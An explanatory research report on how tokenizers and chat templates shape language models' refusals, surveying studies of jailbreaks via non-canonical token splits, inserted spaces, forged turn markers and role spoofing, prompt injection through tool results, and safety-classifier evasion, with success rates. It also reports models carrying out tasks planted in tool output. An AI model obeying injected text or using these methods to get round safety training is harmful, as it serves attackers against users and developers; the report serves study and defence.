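# How tokenization and chat templates change language models' responses to adversarial prompts

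## What happens to a message before a language model reads it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a single byte, and the model receives each one as a number, its token id, rather than as letters. Two pieces of software convert a person's message into these numbers. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens and looks up their ids. The chat template, a set of formatting rules, joins the messages of a conversation into one sequence and labels who is speaking. Developers train chat models on sequences in this form, including when they train them to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have found that changing the tokens or the template can alter what a model refuses and whose instructions it follows, in some cases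 even when every character of the text stays the same.

### From words to token ids

Someone using the repository for Qwen3-8B, one of Alibaba's Qwen language models, posted a short conversation along with its token ids. In the conversation, the user writes "Hello assistant" and the model answers "Hello user"; the user then asks "How are you?" and the model answers "I'm good". Chat software stores this as a list of four messages, each with a role and some content. Qwen3-8B receives it as a sequence of 35 numbers, only eleven of which represent the text of the messages. The other 24 are structure: ten control tokens (reserved for marking things like the start of a turn), four role names and ten line-break tokens.

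The eleven come from byte-pair encoding, a method that Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch applied to machine translation in 2016. Its training phase runs once, before the language model itself is trained. Suppose the training text contains only "sand" five times, "hand" four times, "sat" three times and "can" twice. Every word starts out as single letters. The program counts neighbouring pairs and finds "a" followed by "n" eleven times, "n" followed by "d" nine times, "s" followed by "a" eight times, and other pairs less often. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, "an", and counts again. Now "an" followed by "d" is the most frequent pair, with nine occurrences, so the program adds "and" to the vocabulary. On the next count, "s" followed by "and" is the most frequent, with five, which yields "sand". If training stops there, the vocabulary holds the single letters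 plus "an", "and" and "sand", and the three merges, in the order they were made, form the list of merge rules.

To encode new text, the tokenizer applies the rules in that order. The word "sand" goes from four letters to "s", "an", "d", then to "s", "and", and ends as a single token. The word "hand" stops at "h" and "and" because training ended before that pair was merged. Real tokenizers work the same way, but with bytes instead of letters and many more merges. Qwen's *Key Concepts* reports that byte-pair encoding produces 151,643 tokens for its models and gives the example of "tokenization" splitting into "token" and "ization". A token covers three to four characters of English on average and fewer than two of Chinese. Since all text consists of bytes, the tokenizer can encode any text, though Qwen's *tokenization note* warns that uncommon text may be split into single bytes.

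A second tokenizer, trained on other text, will split the same word differently. If its training text contains "sat" six times, "sad" five times, "end" five times and "sand" twice, the first three merges are "sa", "nd" and "sat", and "sand" becomes "sa" plus "nd". Both vocabularies are toys, but different training text is the main reason real model families split words differently. Families also differ in how many merges they keep and in how they divide text before merging. The code that Alibaba Cloud published for the first Qwen models separates contractions from the word before them and isolates every digit, so a year such as 2026 always takes four tokens. The posted conversation fits this pattern, with "I'm" taking two ids, 40 and 2776.

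This kind of tokenizer also attaches a space to the word that follows it, so a word with a space in front is a different token from the same word without one. In the conversation, the word "assistant" has the id 17847 in the user's greeting and the id 77091 as the role name at the start of the model's turn. Each id selects a learned list of numbers, called its input vector. The id numbers themselves are unrelated, so any connection the model makes between the two tokens comes from training.

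Replaying the merge rules gives exactly one result for each string, called its canonical tokenization, but other sequences of tokens from the vocabulary can decode to the same string. With the first toy vocabulary, four sequences decode to "sand": the whole word, "s" plus "and", "s" plus "an" plus "d", and the four letters. The tokenizer produces only the first. Some developers train on the alternatives as well, a technique known as subword regularisation, but a model trained in the ordinary way is trained almost entirely on canonical sequences. Anyone who can bypass the tokenizer and give the model token ids can send any of the four.

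### One conversation in two templates

The steps so far don't mark who wrote each part of a prompt. Early chat prompts marked the writer in plain text, with "User:" before one passage and "Assistant:" before the next, but anybody can type "Assistant:" into a message. In 2023 OpenAI introduced ChatML (Chat Markup Language), which puts reserved tokens around every turn. According to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, OpenAI trained its GPT-35-Turbo model on these tokens, which divide a prompt into a system message, where the developer sets out how the model should behave, and the user and assistant messages that follow. Models that call tools or write out their reasoning before they answer needed further labels. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool as the five standard roles.

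Qwen3 still uses the ChatML layout. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, uses its own layout, documented in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Both families are older than today's leading models, but anyone can download and inspect their tokenizers and templates, whereas many hosted services accept only strings and hide the remaining steps. Here is what each template adds to the posted conversation. In the actual text, the marker names are in angle brackets, most with a vertical bar on either side of the name.

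| Place in the sequence | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first message | nothing | begin_of_text (id 128000) |
| Opening of a user turn | im_start, the word "user", a line break (ids 151644, 872, 198) | start_header_id, the word "user", end_header_id, a blank line |
| Opening of an assistant turn | im_start, the word "assistant", a line break (ids 151644, 77091, 198) | start_header_id, the word "assistant", end_header_id, a blank line |
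| Before the text of the latest reply | an opening and a closing "think" marker, each followed by a blank line (ids 151667, 271, 151668, 271) | nothing |
| End of every turn | im_end, a line break (ids 151645, 198) | eot_id (id 128009), with no line break |

The user's greeting therefore reaches Qwen3 as seven numbers: 151644, 872, 198, 9707, 17847, 151645, 198, of which the fourth and fifth are the greeting itself. Llama 3's template puts the same two words after a header that has a marker on each side of the role name, and the next header directly follows the end marker. Over the whole conversation, Llama 3's template inserts thirteen control tokens and Qwen3's inserts ten. In both families the role name is an ordinary token, so one common English word in a reserved position distinguishes a user's turn from the model's own. The Llama ids in the table come from the documentation for PyTorch,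 a machine-learning library.

The two "think" markers enclose the model's reasoning, and here the block is empty. Only the latest reply has one because Qwen's format removes reasoning from earlier rounds before the model reads the conversation, except during multi-step tool use.

When a reply is still to come, the sequence has to end at the point where the model should start writing. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, an early study of how templates affect safety, write a single-turn prompt as

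x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where ⊕ joins token sequences, b and e are the markers that begin and end a turn, r₁ and r₂ are the role names of user and assistant, and m is the message. The model continues from r₂ until it produces e itself, at which point the software stops it. Leave off the last two terms and the model may carry on writing the user's message instead of answering, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts most of the models discussed here. The guide also covers the opposite case, a prefill, in which an application writes the start of the assistant's reply and the model continues from there. A programmer who wants structured data might supply an opening brace and the first field name.

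The layout of a chat template is an arbitrary choice. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models that started from the same base model but use different markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses the user's messages in a pair of instruction tags, while Zephyr-7B marks each message with the speaker's role. Layouts also change within a model family. Llama 2 enclosed user messages in instruction tags, according to Meta's page for that model, and Llama 3 switched to headers with role names. Llama 3.1 kept Llama 3's multi-turn format, and its sample system message opens with two lines of dates. Meta renamed the header and end-of-turn markers for Llama 4.

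Chat templates differ in how they separate tool results from user messages. Llama 4's template gives tool results their own role, written as "ipython". Qwen3's template puts them inside a user turn, between an opening and a closing tag, and Qwen describes them as "special user messages". A web page fetched by a Qwen3 agent (a model that acts through tools) therefore arrives under the label "user", and the model must rely on the tags just inside the turn to distinguish it from a request by the actual user.

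### The same marker as one token or six

A marker gets its special role from its reserved id rather than its characters. A tokenizer normally scans the text for reserved strings before any merging starts and replaces each one with its reserved id. If this scan is turned off, byte-pair encoding treats the characters like any others. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Qwen3, whose twelve-character marker for opening a turn can reach the model as one reserved id or as six ordinary tokens. Both decode to the same text, so the request, the served text and the audit log look the same either way.

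A turn marker encoded as one reserved id is a different input to the model from the same marker split into six ordinary tokens. The reserved id has its own input vector, which is used at every genuine turn boundary during chat training, while the vectors for the six ordinary tokens are also used in all kinds of other text, including program code and punctuation. The tokenizer's settings determine which encoding a typed marker gets. With default settings, all 256 chat tokenizers audited in *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) produced the reserved id.

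### Refusals, ranks and attacks

A base model, trained only on a large body of text, will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it on conversations, partly by showing it good replies and partly by rewarding the replies that people prefer. Some of those conversations teach it to refuse, typically with an apology and a short explanation. All of them are formatted with the chat template, so the model learns to refuse after one particular arrangement of tokens. Jiang and colleagues base their study on the observation that the model has to follow this format but a malicious user doesn't.

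Training also gives the roles different ranks. The instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, ranks the system message above the user and the user above anything a tool returns. Tool output has no authority to give instructions at all. If a developer's system message tells a travel assistant to answer in French, a user who asks for English still gets French. If the assistant then opens a hotel's web page that says "reply in German", it should treat that sentence as information about the page and not act on it. The model's own reasoning is hard to place in this order, because the model is meant to act on its conclusions even though they aren't instructions from anyone. Ye and colleagues treat that trust as a privilege that an attacker can try to gain.

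Developers train models to follow the rule, and no separate program enforces it. To follow it, a model must keep track of which role each passage belongs to. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a two-layer network could in principle do this just by looking back to the most recent control token and reading the role name after it. They found that models also rely on other cues, some of which an attacker can fake.

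This arrangement allows two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The user is the attacker, trying to get around the developer's policy. In a prompt injection, the user is more often the victim. The attacker plants text in something the model will read, and the model obeys it as if it came from someone with the authority to give instructions. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the agent reading it to wire money to a certain account. The terms are not entirely settled. Ye and colleagues also count jailbreaks as prompt injection when a user's message imitates a higher-ranking role, and they call attacks that arrive through a tool "agent hijacking". This report separates jailbreaks from prompt injections because researchers measure them differently.

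### How researchers count a success

The common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is met. For jailbreaks, Jiang and colleagues define it as the percentage of queries that produce harmful responses. Their results vary widely with the method used to identify those responses. One method searches each response for stock phrases of refusal and counts everything else as harmful. The other asks a second language model to judge. When Jiang and colleagues removed all control tokens from prompts to Vicuna, an open model from 2023, phrase matching gave a success rate of 90.6% and the judge model gave 40.4%. Phrase matching counts a reply that rambles without refusing as a success, while the judge model would probably count it as a failure. Phrase matching can also give the lower rate. In one attack on Google's Gemini Pro, it gave 70.2% and the judge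 model gave 83.5%. Those models are long superseded, but the disagreement is a reason to check which method produced any newer figure.

Four benchmarks recur in this research, two for each kind of attack. HarmBench contains several hundred harmful behaviours and uses a trained classifier to judge the replies. StrongREJECT contains 313 harmful requests that a model should refuse. InjecAgent gives an agent a tool response with a planted instruction and checks whether the agent calls the attacker's tool next. AgentDojo runs complete tasks over several steps and counts an attack as successful only if the planted goal has been achieved after the tools run.

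InjecAgent's criterion is the looser of the two for injections, since an agent may call a tool and still fail to do what the attacker wanted. Neither benchmark separates a model that ignores planted text from one that would have declined the task whoever asked. Edelman and colleagues therefore ran the malicious tasks from AgentDojo's office-work suite twice, once planted in a tool result and once as a direct request from the user. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 carried out 29.7% of the planted tasks, which looks like moderate resistance until one sees that it carried out 28.6% when the user asked. By that comparison the planted text had as much authority as the user. (The set-up was generous to the attacker, who could insert any text without the tool filtering it.)

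Small differences between success rates also deserve some suspicion. Zhan and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs should give the same output. They didn't, because the serving software groups requests differently from run to run, which changes the rounding errors. Between 0.8% and 23.7% of individual outcomes flipped across identical runs, depending on the model and the attack, although overall success rates moved by no more than 1.4 percentage points. Gaps between studies can be far larger. For forged template markers on Qwen3-8B, Zhan and colleagues measured 84.8% success on InjecAgent's direct-harm cases, while Hwan Chang and colleagues had earlier reported 65.9%. The earlier team used a hosted service whose tokenization outsiders can't observe, so the models may not have received the same token ids.

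### Three things that can vary

That last comparison shows why it helps to keep three variables apart.

Ordinary words can be split into tokens differently without changing the visible text or the markers. For example, Qwen3 could receive the word "assistant" in the user's greeting as several short tokens instead of the single id 17847.

The markers' token ids can also change while the text stays the same. When a tool result contains a forged turn, the marker that starts the turn may be encoded as the single special token 151644 or as six ordinary tokens.

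The template's layout can change, which alters the text itself. For example, a header may be missing, there may be an extra line break, the markers may come from another model family, or someone may have already written the start of the reply.

Many experiments change two of these at once. If a researcher gives Qwen3 a prompt in Llama 3's format, the layout is new to the model, and Qwen3's tokenizer also splits the Llama markers into ordinary tokens because it has no reserved ids for them. Zhan and colleagues criticize earlier work on template attacks for this reason, since altering the visible markers changed both the text and the ids. Studies of unusual splits had the reverse limitation. They re-split only strings that had no reserved ids, so they couldn't test the effect of removing one. Comparisons between model families are even harder to interpret. Qwen3 and Llama 3 differ in all three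 respects, as well as in their weights and training data, so a difference in their attack success rates can't be attributed to any one of these.

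## Do models still understand text that is split into unusual tokens?

The split of ordinary words is the easiest of these three variables to change on its own. Models trained almost entirely on canonical sequences usually still understand at least some text that is split differently. How much they understand depends on the model, the language and how finely the text is split.

### How many splits a word has

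A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps between neighbouring characters. A split can either cut or not cut at each gap, so there are at most 2^(n−1) splits. The word "garden" has five gaps, so it has 32 possible splits, from the whole word down to six single letters.

A real vocabulary allows fewer splits, because every piece has to be a token. Suppose a tokenizer has learned the single letters plus "ar", "en", "gar", "den" and "garden". It can cover the first half of "garden" in three ways ("gar", "g" plus "ar", or three letters) and the second half in three ways ("den", "d" plus "en", or three letters). That gives nine splits, and the whole word as one token makes ten. Each of the other 22 needs a piece, such as "ga" or "rd", that isn't in the vocabulary.

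In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 52 ways to split the word "Tokens" under Llama 2's tokenizer. Six letters allow at most 32 splits, so the higher count is probably due to the tokenizer putting a space in front of the word, since seven characters allow up to 64. The abstract of their paper can be split in more than 10^267 ways. A program can still count these splits quickly by working through the text one position at a time, much as in the "garden" example. But Geh and colleagues proved that finding the split to which a model gives the highest probability is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for long texts. Experiments therefore rely on samples or partial searches.

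The canonical split usually takes nearly all of the probability, as it does for "Tokens", but there are exceptions. Google's Gemma model assigned a probability of 0.474 to the canonical split of "tongueless" ("tong", "uel", "ess") and 0.518 to the more sensible split ("tongue", "less"). Models also produce non-canonical sequences when they generate long text, mostly in code and in languages other than English.

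### What models can still do with re-split text

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Each model received the questions in their canonical tokenization, then in a random, finer split, then with every character as its own token. Ghosh and Jyothi (*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, 2026) repeated the test on two newer models, using six tasks in 27 languages. They re-split the whole question, including the answer options, but did not change the system prompt or the control tokens. The table shows each model's score on the re-split text as a share of its canonical score.

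| Model | Study | Random split | One character per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Zheng and colleagues | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Zheng and colleagues | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Zheng and colleagues | 73.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ghosh and Jyothi | 76.2% | 59.0% |

The often-quoted 93.4% is thus the best result from one study, and it is an average. On a set of school science questions, Qwen-2.5-7B's score fell only 1.8 points from 86.4, while OLMo-2-7B's fell 37.4 points from 77.0. But Qwen's score fell 16.8 points on puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to.

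Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies and did much worse in the multilingual one. The tasks differ, which may explain part of the gap, but language also matters. Ghosh and Jyothi found that English scores stayed fairly stable as the splits became finer, while scores in Basque and Hungarian fell further. Languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces were the most sensitive. When they repeated one benchmark using only splits within 5% of the canonical length, most of the loss remained, which suggests that it came mainly from the unfamiliar pieces rather than the extra length of re-split text.

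Unusual splits improve accuracy on a few tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it splits 1000000 into "100", "000", "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, as people do with commas, the model's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting text into single characters raised its score at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. Merely tolerating unusual tokens wouldn't produce these gains, so they are good evidence that the model uses what the tokens contain.

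Zheng and colleagues traced the ability to understand unusually split text to chat training. They compared versions of two open model families, OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, from before and after each training stage. When a request was split into single characters, the base models wrote near-gibberish full of doubled letters, though often on the right subject. The replies became fluent after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example conversations.

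A further experiment with a one-billion-parameter Llama model showed that two parts of that stage mattered, the real exchanges and the marked boundary between instruction and reply. As a rough measure of fluency, Zheng and colleagues used the share of words in a reply that are among the 10,000 most common English words. The score was 0.79 after ordinary chat training, but 0.07 when they joined each instruction directly to its reply with no template in between. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels preserved the ability, so it didn't depend on reserved markers. A template wasn't enough by itself, because the score reached only 0.18 when they cut ordinary passages in two and formatted the halves as a question and a reply.

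Their explanation is that models mistake unusual splits for misspellings. The base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B could both repeat an oddly split word correctly about 90% of the time. But neither did much better than chance (48.2% and 55.8%) at telling a real misspelling from a correctly spelled word in an odd split. A base model continues in the style of the text before it, including its mistakes, while a chat model has learned to answer in clean prose even when the question is messy.

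Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) read the same literature more pessimistically in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, calling language models "surprisingly brittle". They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama on puzzles about the letters inside words, a task where splits should matter more than usual. After they trained the model on canonical splits, random splits cut its accuracy by 29.8%. Training it on varied splits kept its accuracy nearly constant as the test splits became finer, and it did no worse on canonical text.

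It is less clear whether that remedy extends to larger models and broader tasks. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on English science questions, using 30 copies of each question, each split differently. Its accuracy on randomly split questions across all the languages rose from 71.8% to 74.8%, but its accuracy on canonical text also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the relative loss from re-splitting stayed at about 8.6%. Fine-tuning on 30 identical canonical copies of each question also raised the random-split accuracy, to 73.7%, so most of the improvement seems to come from practice at the task.

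### What happens to refusals

A model can understand a harmful request that is split into unusual tokens and still fail to refuse it. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) tested both comprehension and refusal on three small models: Llama 3 (one billion parameters), Gemma 2 (two billion) and OLMo 2 (seven billion). The developers have since replaced all three.

To test comprehension, they wrote 15 multiple-choice questions, such as one asking for the capital of France, and sampled 128 splits at each distance from the canonical one. Distance is the number of new tokens a split introduces, so splitting "garden" into "gar" and "den" counts as two. Accuracy declined gradually as distance grew. Fifteen questions are too few to measure the rate of decline precisely, but Zheng and colleagues found the same decline with finer splits on their much larger set.

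Then they took a single harmful request, drew 16 random splits at each distance and generated 32 replies to each split. They scored the replies with StrongREJECT's evaluator, which gives 0 to a refusal and values nearer 1 to a reply that answers the request. The canonical split tended to score lowest. OLMo 2's scores kept rising with distance, while Llama 3's rose and then fell, perhaps because the model understood the request less well by then. (OLMo 2 came last for comprehension in Zheng and colleagues' tests, but those tests compared it with models of its own size.) A low score at the largest distances shouldn't count as safety, because the model may have failed to understand the request.

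The three case studies used splits selected by a search, so they show what a determined attacker can achieve rather than what happens by accident. The first, on jailbreaks, kept the words of each request the same. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the average StrongREJECT score rose from 0.023 to 0.275 for Llama 3, from 0.020 to 0.150 for Gemma 2 and from 0.015 to 0.214 for OLMo 2. The share of replies that a judge model gave its highest harmfulness rating rose from 1.1% to 23.7% for Llama 3, and from under 1% to 6.1% for Gemma 2 and 10.8% for OLMo 2.

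Geh and colleagues also tested three earlier jailbreak methods that add to or rewrite the text. Re-splitting beat all three on Llama 3, but at least one of them scored higher on AdvBench for both Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. The researchers suspect that Llama 3's safety training had covered the older methods. If so, resistance to one kind of attack doesn't reliably predict resistance to another, and a ranking of model families by robustness depends on which attacks are tested.

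The second case study tested safety classifiers, separate models that check a prompt before the chat model answers. Llama Guard let through 3.3% of the AdvBench requests in canonical form and 16.2% in the selected splits. ShieldGemma's rate rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, so most of its misses cannot be attributed to the unusual splits. Each classifier shares a tokenizer with the chat model used to select the splits, so it could receive the same token ids. A filter with a different tokenizer receives a different sequence from the model it protects.

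In the third, on prompt injection, a user made a harmless request, such as how to make apple pie, and an attacker appended an instruction to print an offensive sentence. Only the attacker's text was split into unusual tokens. Across 440 combinations of request, instruction and sentence, with 64 replies to each, the selected splits raised the success rate on all three models. The measure was crude. A reply counted as a success if it contained the sentence and no stock refusal phrase, although models often garbled or censored the words. The set-up also differed from an attack through a poisoned web page, because the attacker's text was added to the user's own request instead of arriving through a tool, and the attacker could decide how the model's software would tokenize it.

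Chat training may teach a model to answer a question under almost any split, but to refuse a harmful one mainly under the canonical split. That would reconcile these results with the finding that chat training makes models robust to odd splits. Geh and colleagues similarly suggest that pretraining is large enough for a model to learn a word's meaning across many splits, but safety training is not.

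### Choosing ids and typing text

All the experiments above keep the text the same and change the token ids. An ordinary user of a chat website can't do this, because the service's tokenizer gives the canonical split of whatever they type. Choosing the ids requires either a copy of the model's weights or an interface that accepts token ids in place of text. Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *The Tokens Remember* that someone who runs an open-weight model locally can feed it raw ids, while a hosted service may enforce the canonical split.

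A service that accepts only strings therefore blocks the attack studied by Geh and colleagues, but it somewhat hinders customers who need token-level access for work such as fine-tuning. Their attack's search also needs the model's output probabilities, which many providers hide. Accepting only strings also limits outside testing because, as Zhan and colleagues note, a string-only interface can't express the difference between two encodings of the same text.

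A service that does accept token ids can instead decode them into text and tokenize that text again, which restores the canonical split. Geh and colleagues warn that this may lose information, because different ids sometimes decode to the same string. They counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2's vocabulary and far more in those of Llama 3 and OLMo 2. The loss is probably small for ordinary prose. Measures like this can't protect an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

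Changing the characters, by contrast, is something a user can do with only a text box. If somebody types "g4rden", the toy tokenizer from earlier can no longer use its token for the whole word and produces "g", "4", "r", "den". This is the canonical split of the altered string, so re-tokenizing does not defend against the change, though anyone who reads the log can see the altered spelling. Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, study refusals under changes of this kind, including spaces inserted into words.

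Users typing into a text box can also trigger an older problem by entering under-trained tokens, which hardly occur in the model's training text. The vocabulary can include such tokens because the tokenizer is built before the model is trained. The model has no useful input vector for them, so it may behave oddly even when the split is canonical. Sander Land and Max Bartolo searched model vocabularies for these tokens in 2024. Re-splitting an ordinary word is different because the resulting pieces are mostly short and common.

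The percentages in the table may not hold for typed misspellings, which change the text as well as the tokens. But the results may be similar, because Llama-3.1-8B could barely distinguish an unusual split from a real misspelling, even though a person can see only the misspelling.

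## Why does refusal weaken when words are broken into unfamiliar pieces?

Li and colleagues propose that safety training teaches a model to react to harmful words in their usual tokens. Typing spaces or digits into a word breaks it into unfamiliar pieces, which they think don't trigger that reaction, so refusals weaken. They argue that the training never corrected this because its examples contained only unaltered text. They tested each step of this explanation on five small open models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. They have good evidence that harmful words matter most, but much weaker evidence that the training data is the cause.

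### The logit gap

Before a model picks a token, it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If one token's logit exceeds another's by d, the model gives the first token e^d times the probability of the second. Li and colleagues compare two groups of tokens at the first position of the reply:

gap = highest logit of any refusal token − highest logit of any compliance token

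The refusal group has six members, including "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". The compliance group has four, including "Sure" and "Here". Suppose a model gives "I" a logit of 14, "Sorry" 12, "Here" 9 and "Sure" 6. The gap is 14 − 9 = 5, and the model is about 148 times as likely to begin with "I" as with "Here". Then someone inserts spaces into the request, and the highest logits in the two groups become 10 for "I" and 11.5 for "Here". The gap is now −1.5, which makes "Here" about 4.5 times as likely as "I". (The measure is crude, since "I" can also begin "I'd be glad to help".)

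Spaces are a useful test because tokenizers separate text at spaces before merging anything, so a space inside a word always splits it but leaves every letter in place. Li and colleagues took 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench and used a program to search for places where added spaces would lower the gap. The added spaces turned the gap negative for 80% to 100% of the prompts that began with a positive gap, depending on the model.

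| Model | Prompts whose gap turned negative | Resulting replies that a judge found at least partly harmful | How well the gap predicts refusal (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41 of 49 (84%) | not judged | 0.66 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 42 of 49 (86%) | 12 of 41 (29%) | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 of 49 (80%) | 22 of 39 (56%) | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 of 41 (100%) | 16 of 41 (39%) | not tested |
| Mistral-7B | 46 of 50 (92%) | 30 of 46 (65%) | 0.80 |

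The rates in the first column are high partly because the search directly targeted the gap. Inserting spaces at random places in prompts to Qwen-3-4B turned only 29% of the gaps negative. So the search shows that every model has vulnerable positions, but other experiments are needed to show that broken words make them vulnerable.

A negative gap often did not lead to a harmful reply. Of the 167 replies that the judge model rated, 30 gave harmful information, 50 gave some with significant caveats, and 87 gave none. The paper's headline figure of 48% combines the first two groups, while the first group alone makes up 18%. The judge saw only the first 300 characters of each reply, so it could have missed harmful material later in the text.

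The last column shows the AUC from a separate test of the measure on 100 prompts per model. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt has a larger gap than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.84 across the four models together, but nearly perfect for Llama and poor for Qwen-2.5-7B.

The gap is only a partial proxy for refusal because it describes one token. Safety training acts mostly on the first few output tokens, so the first is a sensible place to measure, but a model can begin with "Here" and then give harmless general advice, or misread the request and answer something else. A pilot experiment by Li and colleagues shows that the gap and the model's behaviour can move in opposite directions. They fine-tuned models on the preferred answers in a public safety dataset, many of which are only the less harmful of two answers.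 Afterwards, added spaces turned the gap negative less often (25% to 55% of the time, down from 78% to 92%), which would indicate greater robustness, but the models now refused only 8% to 17% of harmful prompts.

### Harmful words and neutral words

To find out which parts of a prompt matter, Li and colleagues replaced single letters one at a time, about 520,000 times across four models. Every replacement changed the tokens, but only 13% to 25% of replacements moved the gap by more than one. A judge model, which was not given the gap, labelled the words that carried the harmful meaning, and the sensitive positions tended to fall in those words. The effect would have been more even if any change to the token sequence were enough to weaken refusal. Still, between 35% and 63% of positions, depending on the model, had at least one replacement that moved the gap noticeably, so the sensitivity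 is not confined to a few letters.

A second experiment compared the effects of altering harmful and neutral words. The researchers created up to 200 altered copies of each of 200 prompts, changing one word per copy. On Llama-3.1-8B, altering a harmful word produced at least one reply without a refusal phrase for 40.9% of prompts, compared with 13.3% for a neutral word. All six models tested, including Qwen-2.5-72B, showed this difference. It was smallest on Mistral-7B, at 74.3% for harmful words and 58.1% for neutral ones. Equally small edits to neutral words had less effect, so general disruption can't be the whole explanation.

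Some of those replies may only reflect confusion, though, because altering a harmful word also hides what the request is about. When a judge model assessed the replies instead, altering a harmful word still had a larger effect on four of the six models, but Mistral-7B showed no difference and Qwen-2.5-72B showed a slight difference in the other direction.

Li and colleagues also tried eight kinds of Unicode change that add tokens next to harmful words without splitting them. These moved the gap by 0.48 on average, compared with 1.07 for ordinary spaces. This is evidence that some unexpected tokens do more damage than others, though the control ran only on Qwen-3-4B and the Unicode changes still had some effect. All of these edits change the visible text as well as the tokens. Geh and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping every character the same, and refusals still weakened.

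*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) provides independent evidence that single words matter. The researchers tested eight models, including some from newer generations than those above, such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. They appended one unrelated harmful word to each of 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered, and refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. They also replaced the most influential word with a synonym in harmless prompts that a model had wrongly refused, and refusals fell by 3 to 28 points. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points.

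Zhang and colleagues measured how far each of 71,583 words pushed Qwen3.5-4B's internal state towards refusal. They could predict the size of the push quite well from the word's input vector (a rank correlation of 0.78). This suggests that splitting a word could weaken refusal, because the model then receives the vectors of its pieces instead of a single vector for the whole word. This is an inference, since the experiments varied which word appeared, not how the tokenizer split it.

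### Where in the network refusal fails

These models are all transformers, which keep a vector for each position in the text and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector. At the end, the model compares the result with a learned output vector for every token to get the logits. Because the layers' contributions add up, Li and colleagues could estimate how much each one adds to the gap:

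gap ≈ sum over all layers of (w_r − w_a) · u

Here u is what a layer adds at the position just before the reply, and w_r and w_a are the output vectors of the leading refusal and compliance tokens. If a model had five layers that contributed −2, −1, −3, +4 and +7, for example, the gap would be 5. The real models showed a similar pattern. In Qwen-3-4B, most layers pushed towards compliance, but a few late layers outweighed them, with layer 35 alone adding 53. Adding up the layers' contributions accounted for 65% to 87% of the gap, and the rest came from interactions between layers that addition misses.

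The researchers conclude that the refusal signal is in roughly the last 30% of the layers. That fits Qwen-3-4B, whose main refusal layers run from 28 to 35 out of 36. It fits Llama-3.1-8B less well, since its refusal layers begin at layer 20 of 32 by one count in the paper and at layer 16 by another.

A model may also detect harm in earlier layers than the ones that produce the word "Sorry". In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) subtracted the average internal vector for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a direction that tracks harmfulness. Removing that direction at layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B, about halfway through the model, reduced refusals of harmful prompts to nearly zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most effective layer was 10. The late layers seem to turn an assessment of harm made in earlier layers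 into a choice of words.

To test where broken words do their damage, Li and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the clean prompt and the altered prompt, copied the clean prompt's vector at one layer into the altered run, and measured how much of the gap came back:

restoration = (patched gap − altered gap) / (clean gap − altered gap)

With the invented gaps from before, 5 for the clean prompt and −1.5 for the altered one, a patched gap of 1.75 means that patching restored 3.25 of the 6.5-point difference, or 50%. They credited each layer with the restoration it added over the layer below.

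The weakest step in this account is the location of the damage, because the results don't clearly point to the late layers. Patching helped most at layer 19 of 36 in Qwen-3-4B, 19 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B, 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 9 of 32 in Mistral-7B. Gemma-3-4B was the only model in which it helped most at the end. The test used 20 prompts per model, and the margins of error were 16 to 21 percentage points, nearly as large as many of the effects. In a later run on the same models, part of the retraining study, patching the earliest layers closed almost the whole gap, and patching the late ones closed little of it. That is hard to reconcile with the described method, since one would expect a clean vector to help more when inserted near the end, where few layers remain to change it.

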